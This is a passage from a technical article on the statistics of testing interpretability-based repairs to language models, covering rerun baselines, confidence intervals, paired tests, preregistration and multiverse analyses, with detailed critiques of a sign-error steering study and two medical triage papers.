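| 8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 |

For the uneven vector, going from four runs to sixteen takes four times the compute and reduces the error by only 0.4 points. Once W/m is well below B, more reruns stop helping, and only adding more failures reduces the error further. Researchers who treated four runs of each failure as 920 separate cases would report an error of 1.7 points instead of 2.3.

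Clustering reduces the effective sample size. If the 230 failures came from 46 questions, each worded five ways, and the vector affected all wordings of a question alike, one run per arm would give an error of 4.8 points instead of 3.4.

The best number of reruns also depends on what a failure costs to find. If each one takes c runs to find and each repetition takes two more, one per arm, the cheapest design has

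m = √(c·W / 2B)

Finding 230 failures took 1,000 runs, so c is about 4.3 and the best m for the uneven vector is two or three.

Wang found that averaging several runs often makes differences between models much easier to detect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a typical comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance if it ignores that both models answered the same questions. Pairing the answers by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Braun and colleagues found that the effects of steering can be very uneven, so steering may benefit less from averaging.

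Whether B matters depends on the claim. Wang points out that someone who cares only about a fixed set of questions needs to consider only the noise between runs. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar ones, and explains that the two need different calculations. Its guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses mixed models, a form of regression that can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

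Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every chance becomes 0 or 1, which removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions. If the model answers in a single token without reasoning first, researchers can instead use the probability of the correct token. This gives p₀ and p₁ directly and makes W zero without changing the temperature.

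### Choosing an interval and a test

The textbook 95% interval for a success rate p̂ over n cases is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It fails badly for small samples. For the six correct decisions that Li and Li's router touched in Qwen3-8B, none of which broke, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 39%. Its formula is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

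with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several intervals on simulated results, including the textbook interval, which is usually justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often in smaller samples. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well. For small sets of paired or clustered questions, only Bayesian models designed for such data were reliable. The simulations favoured these models by drawing the true rates from the distribution the models assumed, but the models still generally did at least as well as the textbook method when the rates came from other distributions.

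Comparing two arms on the same failures calls for a paired test. For one run per arm, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the arms disagree. Suppose the rerun solves 88 of the 230 failures and the steered model solves 100, including 63 that the rerun also solves. Steering alone then solves 37 and the rerun alone solves 25. If steering made no difference, either arm would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these 62 cases, and a split at least as uneven as 37 to 25 would have a probability of 0.16.

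Both runs have to be new. Against the original run, an inert vector would score 88 to 0.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether compressing a model lowers its accuracy. On about 25,000 questions, they detected a loss of only 0.79 points in a Llama model (p = 0.00002). They also suggest saving compute by dropping questions whose results never change across ten runs of the original model. This is unsuitable for a repair study, because the dropped questions include the failures that never recover by chance. Even in their own check, dropping the questions missed 14% of the changes caused by one form of compression.

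McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, so it is unreliable when several pairs come from one question. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) applied the test to 500 pairs of runs from 100 tasks. Because the five pairs from each task are not independent, the paper also counts how many tasks improved and how many got worse.

When each question is run several times, researchers can average its results within each arm and analyze the differences between arms. A sign-flip permutation test reverses the signs of randomly chosen differences thousands of times and counts how often the average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. A bootstrap draws questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's runs together, and uses the spread of the resulting averages to form a confidence interval.

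| Design | Interval or test | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate, one run per question | Wilson interval | Question |
| Two arms, one run each | McNemar's test | Question |
| Two arms, several runs each | Sign-flip permutation and bootstrap | Question, with all its runs |
| Several rewordings per question | Sign-flip permutation and bootstrap | Question, with all its rewordings and runs |

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, used the last two methods in a study of AI agents. When an agent reached a state that had preceded earlier failures, their software inserted a written instruction aimed at those failures. A sham version inserted generic advice at the same moments. On 14 tasks with two attempts each, agents succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real instructions and 10 of 28 with the sham.

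The gain was 25 points. Its bootstrap interval, 7.1 to 46.4, excludes zero, but the permutation test gave p = 0.061, which is not significant at the 5% level. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, so the permutation test is probably safer to rely on here. Agarwal and Jain themselves call the effect large but not settled.

### Significant for one direction but not for the other

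Even if the real direction beats the rerun significantly and a random direction does not, it does not follow that the real direction is better than the random one. Researchers sometimes make this mistake. The table shows why the inference fails, using the 230 failures with one run per arm.

| Comparison | Difference, points | Standard error, points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real direction minus rerun | 8 | 3.4 | 0.02 |
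| Random direction minus rerun | 4 | 3.4 | 0.24 |
| Real direction minus random direction | 4 | 3.4 | 0.24 |

Only the last row tests whether the real direction did better than the random one, and the difference could easily be chance.

In *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman calls this a surprisingly common mistake. In his example, one experiment finds an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference of 15 between them has a standard error of 14.1, so it is not significant. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains that even p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments are compatible with the same true effect, because the two results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

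The labels "significant" and "not significant" can mislead, as Agarwal and Jain's results show. The real instructions beat the sham by 25 points, which was not significant, but their smaller lead of 21.4 points over no instructions was significant (p = 0.032).

### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the estimate has to be at least 6.7. If the true gain is 5 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it.

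Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, but it grows quickly once power falls below 50%. The table applies their calculation to the uneven vector, whose true gain is about 5 points.

| Failures | Runs per arm | Standard error, points | Power | Average significant estimate, points |
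|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.3 | 10% | 18 |
| 230 | 1 | 3.4 | 31% | 8.9 |
| 230 | 4 | 2.3 | 60% | 6.5 |
| 850 | 1 | 1.8 | 80% | 5.6 |

One form of the winner's curse arises even when researchers test a single setting, because results get attention based on whether they are significant. Reporting every result, significant or not, removes this bias.

The standard error in Gelman and Carlin's example is nearly the same as for the 230 failures with one run. In a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggests the true difference is well below 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, statistically significant results would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

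The calculation needs a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own inflated estimate would overstate its power. For a repair study, held-out results from similar interventions are a reasonable source. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these error rates are less useful than their popularity suggests. It recommends instead reporting either the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant (6.7 points here), or an estimate corrected for the bias.

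To plan a study, researchers can turn the variance formula around. Following Miller, detecting a true gain of δ with 80% power at the 5% level takes

n = 7.85 × (B + W/m) / δ²

independent cases. For a gain of 5 points from the uneven vector, this is about 840 failures with one run per arm or 370 with four. Researchers can estimate B and W from a pilot with several runs per case.

### Circuits that change with the sample

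The choice of which component to intervene on also has a margin of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) examines this for circuits, which are small sets of connections in a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Search methods score each connection by how much patching it changes the output, average the scores over many inputs, and keep the highest-scoring connections.

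When the team calculated these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean. With a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The team then resampled the inputs 100 times and repeated the whole search each time, using three models and three simple language tasks. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

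Changing the search settings could matter far more. In a small Llama model, the team found circuits using seven combinations of settings and compared each with the most typical one. On a task about completing a sentence with the right name, one circuit and the typical one had 14 distinct connections in total and shared only one. On a task about comparing years, another circuit shared 3 of 35 with the typical one, although both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. Very different circuits can therefore reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well.

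The evidence comes from models with at most about a billion parameters and mostly from one family of search methods. Some circuits had fewer than ten connections, so changing one or two moved the index a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

Researchers testing a repair can check how stable their choice of layer or feature is by resampling the tuning questions, repeating the search, and counting how often the same one ranks first. If a feature ranks first in only 20 of 100 resamples, its net gain on held-out cases may still be real, but the search gives little reason to prefer it to the other candidates.

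## Writing the plan down before the test

A repair study involves dozens of decisions, from what counts as a failure to how many questions to test. Researchers who make some of these decisions after seeing results can mistake chance for a real effect. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers record and date their hypotheses, cases, analyses and pass criteria before they see the data.

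### How flexible analysis produces findings

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used real students and real statistics to support the false conclusion that listening to a song makes people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The researchers got this result by exploiting choices that an ordinary article would not have disclosed.

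They then simulated data with no real effects, 15,000 samples at a time, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom would find a significant result.

| What the researcher may do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Decide whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
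| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

Checking the results more often produces more false positives. When there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each further person per group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will still find a significant effect 22% of the time.

Researchers have the same freedoms in a repair study. They might choose between two graders, keep collecting failures until the gain is significant, or leave out one of three types of question.

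The problem can arise even when researchers run only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that it depends on how many comparisons the researchers could have made if the data had come out differently. Suppose researchers try an inert vector on failures from five school subjects, notice that it did best in geometry, and run a single one-sided test on the geometry questions. If algebra had stood out, they would have tested algebra. The chance that the best of the five subjects gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

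Researchers can honestly say that they never searched their data for a significant result, even if they could have analysed it in other ways. Gelman (2014), in *Questions about too good to be true*, discusses a study whose analysis was consistent with its general hypothesis, although the researchers could have chosen different rules for excluding cases, comparisons and colours to study.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

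Preregistration commits researchers to one analysis plan before the data can influence their choice. In a registered report, a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the researchers collect data. If it accepts them, it agrees to publish the article whatever the results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all 25 later trials had. The share that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (2 of 25). Twelve of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half could have claimed success if the researchers had been free to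 choose the main outcome afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, because much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. The outcomes changed too. In ten of the 17 earlier successes, the main outcome was a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which treatments can often change more easily than they can prevent heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the 25 later trials used such a measurement.

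The gap is even larger in psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 randomly chosen standard articles but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. But researchers chose which format to use, and they may have saved registered reports for ideas they doubted. Isolating the effect of the format would require assigning studies to formats at random.

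### A sample plan

The table lists what researchers should decide before testing a repair and not change afterward, with sample entries for the 1,000-question example. The hypothesis is that raising an SAE feature's activation corrects some of the model's wrong answers.

| Decision | Sample entry | What an open decision would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rule | One wrong answer in a single run at temperature 0.6, according to a named grading program | Redefining failure to fit the cases that improved |
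| Baseline runs | One run to select each case, then four new runs without steering | Stopping while the baseline looks low |
| Split | 200 questions for construction, 200 for tuning and 600 for the test, at random | Moving awkward questions out of the test |
| Candidate features | Three features, listed by number, chosen on the construction questions | Substituting a feature that did well in the test |
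| Strengths and selection rule | Five strengths per feature; keep the setting with the largest net gain on the tuning failures, or the weaker one in a tie | Reporting the setting that did best in the test |
| Controls | 19 random directions at the same KL divergence, with four runs each; one prompt, tuned on the same failures | Dropping a control that did well |
| Break-rate limit | Upper end of the 95% interval for the net break rate below 3%; higher estimated accuracy over all 600 questions | Deciding afterwards that the damage was acceptable |
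| Primary test | Two-sided sign-flip permutation test of steered minus unsteered success on the test failures, at the 5% level; the feature must also beat all 19 random directions | Trying several tests |
| Stopping rule | Use all 600 test questions once and add no others | Adding questions until p falls below 0.05 |

Writing the plan also requires researchers to check whether the study can detect the effect they are looking for. About 138 of the 600 test questions should fail the selection run. If the feature's effect varies across questions as much as the uneven vector's did in the previous section, four runs per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 percentage points.

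The break-rate limit also has to suit the sample. With four runs per arm on the roughly 462 correct answers, the net break rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A feature that breaks nothing would meet the 3% limit about 92% of the time, but a 2% limit only about 61% of the time.

### The sign-error study

Luo and colleagues froze their SteerCheck tests in advance, and Liao and Liang worked from a dated plan in their study of agents. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) also set their plan in advance for *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, which tests whether finding the layers that write a wrong plus or minus sign is enough to correct it. A model working through a long calculation sometimes gets one sign wrong and then does everything after it correctly. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus.

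The researchers gave five models 4×4 matrix determinants to compute and calculus problems that use integration by parts. They collected 3,253 solutions, some with a sign error and some correct, and marked one sign in each. They used a discovery batch of 1,000 to choose the layers and set the pass criteria, and kept the other 2,253 as the held-out batch.

The steering direction came from the model's weights, so the researchers could not have fitted it to the failures. A model scores each possible next token using a vector specific to that token. They subtracted the vector for plus from the vector for minus, adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling step, and set its length to 1. Calling this direction u, they changed the activations at two late layers by

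h' = h − α(h·u)u

With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation. At the highest strength, α = 3, it reverses and doubles the component of h along u.

For this test, the researchers fed each model its own earlier solution, token by token, up to the marked sign, instead of having it write a new one. They intervened at that one position and checked whether plus or minus now had the higher score. The table gives the held-out results at α = 3 for places where the model had written a minus.

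| Model | Determinants: signs flipped in faulty solutions | Determinants: correct signs broken | Integration: signs flipped in faulty solutions | Integration: correct signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 74 of 76 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 114 | 53 of 90 | 39 of 56 | 71 of 91 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17 of 41 | 70 of 93 | 15 of 28 | 63 of 150 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6 of 25 | 49 of 123 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 50 |
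| Phi-4 | 5 of 122 | 2 of 137 | 3 of 68 | 0 of 93 |

Random directions of matched size flipped only one of 923 signs in faulty solutions across both batches, so the effect depends on the direction. Llama's 13 of 14 comes from a small sample, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 99%, but the lower end is still far above Phi-4's interval of 2% to 12%.

The intervention usually failed to correct Phi-4's errors, although they were at least as easy to locate as the other models'. In nearly all of Phi-4's errors, the written sign's lead over the other sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers. The intervention cut that lead by an average of 15 points on the integration problems, compared with 6 in Mistral. But Phi-4 started with much larger leads, and about 15 layers contributed to them, so the written sign usually stayed ahead. A study that reported only the average change in score would have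 ranked Phi-4 above Mistral.

The direction also does not distinguish wrong minus signs from right ones. On determinants, it flipped 35% of the minus signs in Llama's incorrect solutions and broke 97% of those in its correct solutions. Nine of Llama's 42 flips replaced a sign that was already right.

#### What the researchers had frozen

Agarwal and colleagues wrote six plans, one for each model and an extra one for Llama's integration problems. They saved each plan in git, software that records every version of a file, before computing any of the held-out results that plan covered. They kept the test cases and the chosen layers in the same record. Each model's plan contained six predictions, nearly all with numerical pass marks. For Phi-4, they predicted that steering would flip at most 10% of the errors.

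Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. A pass did not always mean a successful repair, because many of the predictions concern where and how the model writes the sign, and several of Phi-4's passed because the intervention failed as expected. Some pass marks were also low, such as flipping 5% of Gemma's errors.

Llama's integration problems had their own plan with 12 criteria, of which 11 passed, so the result of 13 out of 14 is not among the 29. The researchers added Llama's steering test on determinants after freezing the plan, and they label it exploratory.

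Gemma accounts for four of the five near misses. The researchers had frozen layers 55 and 58, and the held-out data later pointed to layers 58 and 60. They report scoring the frozen layers anyway, but elsewhere in the paper they call 58 and 60 the frozen pair and use that pair for the steering results in the table. It is therefore safer to treat Gemma's flip rates as exploratory too.

#### From one sign to a final answer

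After the sign flips, the model must still finish the calculation from the new sign without another mistake to reach a correct answer. This is plausible because its original arithmetic was sound. Agarwal and colleagues let the models continue writing in a few cases, and the results agreed with the replays. They could not score this on a large scale because solutions run to about 4,000 characters and often ended without a readable answer at high intervention strength.

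Someone using the model would also have to know where to intervene. In the study, an annotator used the correct answer to locate the incorrect sign. Steering at every sign would probably ruin many solutions, because the intervention broke many correct minus signs.

### When the registered prediction fails

A dated prediction is especially useful when the result contradicts it. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) tested a claim about the geometry of activations, not a repair. Holonomy measures how much a pair of directions turns when carried around a small loop, which indicates how curved the space is there. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes spanned by two SAE features active on the current text than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The plan required a difference of at least 25%.

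Across 390 text passages in Gemma 2 2B, holonomy was 26% lower in the active planes, with a 95% interval from 14% to 36%. Without the plan, a researcher could easily have presented this as evidence that meaningful directions lie in smoother regions. Richards reports it as a failed prediction and leaves the cause open. The active planes used strongly active features, for instance, so the difference may reflect activation strength instead of meaning.

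Richards changed the design once, before using the main sample. The variance estimate used to plan the sample size came from the wrong point in the model, so Richards measured it again on spare cases, recalculated the sample size and froze the plan a second time. A plan can remain credible after a correction if readers can see when the researcher made the change and what the researcher knew by then.

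In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent. For each model, Pinto estimated the strength that produces half of the full effect in each setting. One predictor ranked the first five models perfectly by the difference between the two settings, which a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of doing. Pinto then registered a prediction that a new model, Gemma-3-12B, would need more strength as an agent than in chat, but it needed only 62% as much.

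Pinto published the failure along with a ledger of 47 registered designs and 299 decision rules. An automated AI system had written the plans, run the experiments and scored the results, so Pinto also checked whether the analysis code could output each verdict the plans allowed. For two rules in a completed study, the code could not output either possible verdict. Pinto wrote the missing code after seeing the data and acknowledges that the scoring was not blind. The ledger also marks some studies that the system planned after their data existed.

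Researchers can avoid ending up without a verdict by freezing the scoring program along with the plan. Before freezing it, they should test the program on made-up results that ought to pass, fail, or be inconclusive.

### Objections to preregistration

A team can run an entire language-model experiment in private, keep the version that works and then register it. A repair test may take only an afternoon on the team's own machines, and outsiders cannot check the logs, whereas a clinical trial takes years and leaves records in many hospitals. Honest researchers face a milder version of this problem when they decide whether early data belonged to a pilot. Simmons and colleagues list that decision among the choices that raise the rate of false positives. They also concede that their remedy, fuller disclosure, does not help against deliberate deception.

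The date on a git commit is weak evidence of when a plan was written, because it comes from the computer that made the commit and the computer's owner can change it. Depositing the plan with an independent registry is stronger evidence, as is publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Either method proves that the plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already run the test.

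Testing on new problems prevents a team from secretly piloting its intervention on the test cases before registering the plan. If the problems come from a competition held after the plan's date, the team cannot have practised on them. When a program generates the problems, as it did for both tasks in the sign-error study, an outsider can supply a new random seed after registration. An outside group can also keep the test questions private and run the frozen intervention itself. These experiments need few resources, which makes secret pilots possible but also makes it easy for others to repeat the test.

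Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that how much researchers can learn from a test depends on how well its statistical model matches the theory, and that writing the test down early doesn't improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

If the frozen feature in the sample plan passes every criterion, researchers will have good evidence that raising it repairs failures, but not that the feature's label explains why. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that interpretability papers often leave such gaps unstated. None of the ten papers they selected for an audit had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Preregistration is meant only to ensure that the p-value and the estimated gain mean what they appear to mean.

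Others worry that plans hinder discovery. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes a psychology conference where some speakers suggested that exploratory model building gains little from preregistration. The psychologist Richard Shiffrin was among those who argued against preregistration.

A plan for a repair study governs only the test, so it need not restrict exploration. Under the sample plan, researchers can browse features and read transcripts as much as they like on the construction questions, and can report surprises from the test if they label them as unplanned. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek et al., 2019) argues that separating exploration from testing is the main benefit of preregistration, and that making decisions before the analysis takes practice. The later finding about Gemma's layers in the sign-error study is a good hypothesis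 for the next plan.

### Running every defensible analysis

A choice fixed before the test can still be unlucky, as the choice of Gemma's layers may have been. Researchers can therefore also run what psychologists call a multiverse analysis, in which they run every analysis a competent colleague might have chosen and report how far the results agree.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a large study of circuit searches. Méloux and colleagues found that the results of such searches change with the inputs and settings. Mahale's study used GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of disabling connections and the measure of success, and took every option from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a plain statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how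 many components were involved.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. If n_c of the N resulting statements belong to type c, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

1 − (sum over c of n_c(n_c − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

The disagreement came to 73.2%. The most common statement pointed to many components in early layers, and it accounted for only 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common pointed to a few components in late layers and accounted for 28.5%. Agreeing on a single measure of success would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4%.

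Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, statements about the layers alone still conflicted 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the search methods give more consistent results than chance. The overall percentages also depend on which analyses produced a circuit. One measure of success made up a quarter of the grid but supplied 52% of the circuits, because the others often produced none. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

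A repair study could vary the failure rule, the grader and the treatment of unfinished answers, mostly without new model runs. The registered analysis would still supply the main result, and the others would show how much that result depends on choices another team might have made differently. Pinto compared 56 versions of the steering analysis in this way. For every result Pinto accepted, at least 93% of the versions agreed on the direction of the difference, compared with 25% for one result Pinto had already excluded on other grounds. Such a comparison should not produce its own p-value, because the versions share the same data and so are not independent.

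It also cannot correct a bias that all versions of the analysis share. In the 1,000-question example, some failures recover by chance under every failure rule. Without a rerun arm, every version would therefore make an inert vector appear to work.

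## Checking two published medical studies

Two medical papers reach nearly opposite conclusions. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpretability without actionability* that four interpretability methods cannot reliably correct a model that misses medical hazards. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) report in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* that steering SAE features makes a model more accurate on medical exam questions. Both conclusions are weaker than they look, though parts of each hold up.

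### Missed hazards in clinical triage

Basu and colleagues tested whether language models could spot patients who need urgent attention, using 400 short case descriptions, or vignettes. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of these contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians assigned the correct labels.

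The models replied to each vignette in free text. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Steerling-8B, a model that passes part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 of the 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65. These counts come from one run per vignette at temperature 1, and the team does not report rerunning either model unchanged.

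#### Hazard concepts and random concepts

In Steerling, a user can override how active each concept is. For each vignette, the team picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard, leaving the vignette itself out of the calculation, and set them to five levels. The best level was zero, which switches the hazard concepts off, an unexpected result for an intervention meant to make the model notice hazards. The table compares this with switching off random concepts, using the 132 hazards that the physician wrote.

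| Concepts switched off | Misses fixed | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Chance recovery could explain most of these changes. If the model had the same 36% chance of flagging every hazard, an unchanged rerun would fix 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections, which is close to the results with random concepts. The true chances differ between vignettes, so a real rerun would change fewer results, but only a rerun arm could show how many.

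The team's negative conclusion about these concepts is sound, because choosing the best of five levels favoured the hazard concepts and they still did no better than random ones.

#### SAE features that changed nothing

For Qwen, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and found 3,695 features whose activity differed significantly between hazardous and benign vignettes after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They then clamped the top 20 of these features at either their average level in detected hazards or twice that level. Neither setting corrected any misses or turned any detections into misses, and clamping random features had no effect either.

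Basu and colleagues report that no output changed, and suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The lack of any change is surprising because their method replaces the activations with the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction, which alone should alter some replies. In another of their experiments, a weak push along a random direction came with 14 changed results out of 144. A software fault that kept the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result.

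A positive control could rule this out. Ming Liu, whose steering vectors also failed to improve medical answers, used the same software to apply a vector for refusing requests and confirmed that it had an effect (p = 0.008). The triage team reports no such check.

Their autoencoder was also weak. They trained its 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained 65,536 features on a billion tokens, with about 85 active at once. The null result is therefore weak evidence about SAE steering in general.

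#### The vector that fixed 19 misses

The most successful method added a steering vector at layer 23 of Qwen. The vector was the average activation for the 65 detected hazards minus the average for the 79 missed ones, scaled to length 1. A similar method, which the team calls activation patching, added a vector built the same way at layer 22.

| Intervention | Strength | Misses fixed, of 79 | Detections broken, of 65 | Net change |
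|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |
| Vector at layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Vector at layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 | +11 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

The steered runs used greedy decoding, while the original misses and detections came from sampling at temperature 1. The team says greedy decoding made the comparison between steered and unsteered runs reproducible, but it reports no unsteered greedy run and uses the sampled run's counts of 79 and 65 throughout. Some of the 19 fixes may therefore come from the change in decoding.

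The weakest interventions give a rough idea of how many misses the change in decoding alone would fix. At strength 1, three different directions each fixed five to seven misses and broke as many detections. If an unsteered greedy run would have done the same, the best vector's net gain is about 13 of the 79 misses (16%), not 19 (24%). Total detections stayed at 65 in all three cases, so the change in decoding probably does not explain the rise to 80.

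The team chose the best of five strengths on the same cases they used to report the result. The resulting winner's curse is probably modest, because the net gain rose steadily with strength, from 0 at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10. The gain of 15 came from 19 fixes and 4 breaks. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, 23 changed results would split at least this unevenly about 0.3% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for five strengths raises that to 1.3%.

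Such a correction cannot fix the leakage from building the vector out of the same 144 cases it was meant to repair. The team reports that detected and missed hazards lie 0.97 standard deviations apart along the vector, but describes no held-out test of this gap. With groups of this size, pure noise spread over about 34 independent directions would produce the same gap. When choosing the Steerling concepts for each vignette, the team left that vignette out, and they could have done the same here.

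The random control is also incomplete because the team ran out of computing time before testing the random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the random direction did clearly worse than the vector, losing a net six detections while the vector gained a net ten. This favors the vector, but a comparison with only one random direction cannot give a p-value below 1/2.

More seriously, the team reports how many detections the vector broke but not how many false alarms it caused on the 256 benign vignettes. A vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor in every reply would fix all 79 misses and break none of the 65 detections. Without steering, Qwen raised 40 false alarms. If the vector added 15 more, overall accuracy would be no higher than before, though a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary call to a doctor.

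#### Correct replies that the parser missed

Qwen often gave the right advice in words that were not on the list. It might tell the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, while the program looked for "contact your provider". With a refined parser, Qwen's sensitivity, the share of hazards it detected, rose from 0.451 (65 hazards) to 0.729 (105 hazards), so about half of the 79 "failures" were probably correct replies.

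The parser could bias Basu and colleagues' estimates of the interventions' effects if steering changes the wording of correct advice. They argue that it doesn't, because they used it for both steered and unsteered replies. But a vector that made Qwen address the patient directly would appear to fix missed hazards without making the model any better at recognising them. Their vector may encode this difference in wording, since they built it by contrasting replies with and without the listed phrases.

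The refined parser leaves 39 real misses. All 19 fixes could be among them, which would make the apparent repair rate 49%, or all 19 could be changes in wording. The vector could also have produced correct third-person replies that the original parser did not count. Applying the refined parser to the saved steered replies would settle this without new model runs.

#### Which negative conclusions survive

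The team's broadest claim is that Qwen knows the hazards almost perfectly but fails to act on that knowledge. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it ranked a random hazard vignette above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. The team subtracts Qwen's 45.1% sensitivity from this and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

The two numbers are on different scales. The AUROC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of its sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign cases it classifies correctly). The AUROC of Qwen's answers under the original parser is 0.65, so the gap is 33 points. The refined parser would probably narrow the gap further.

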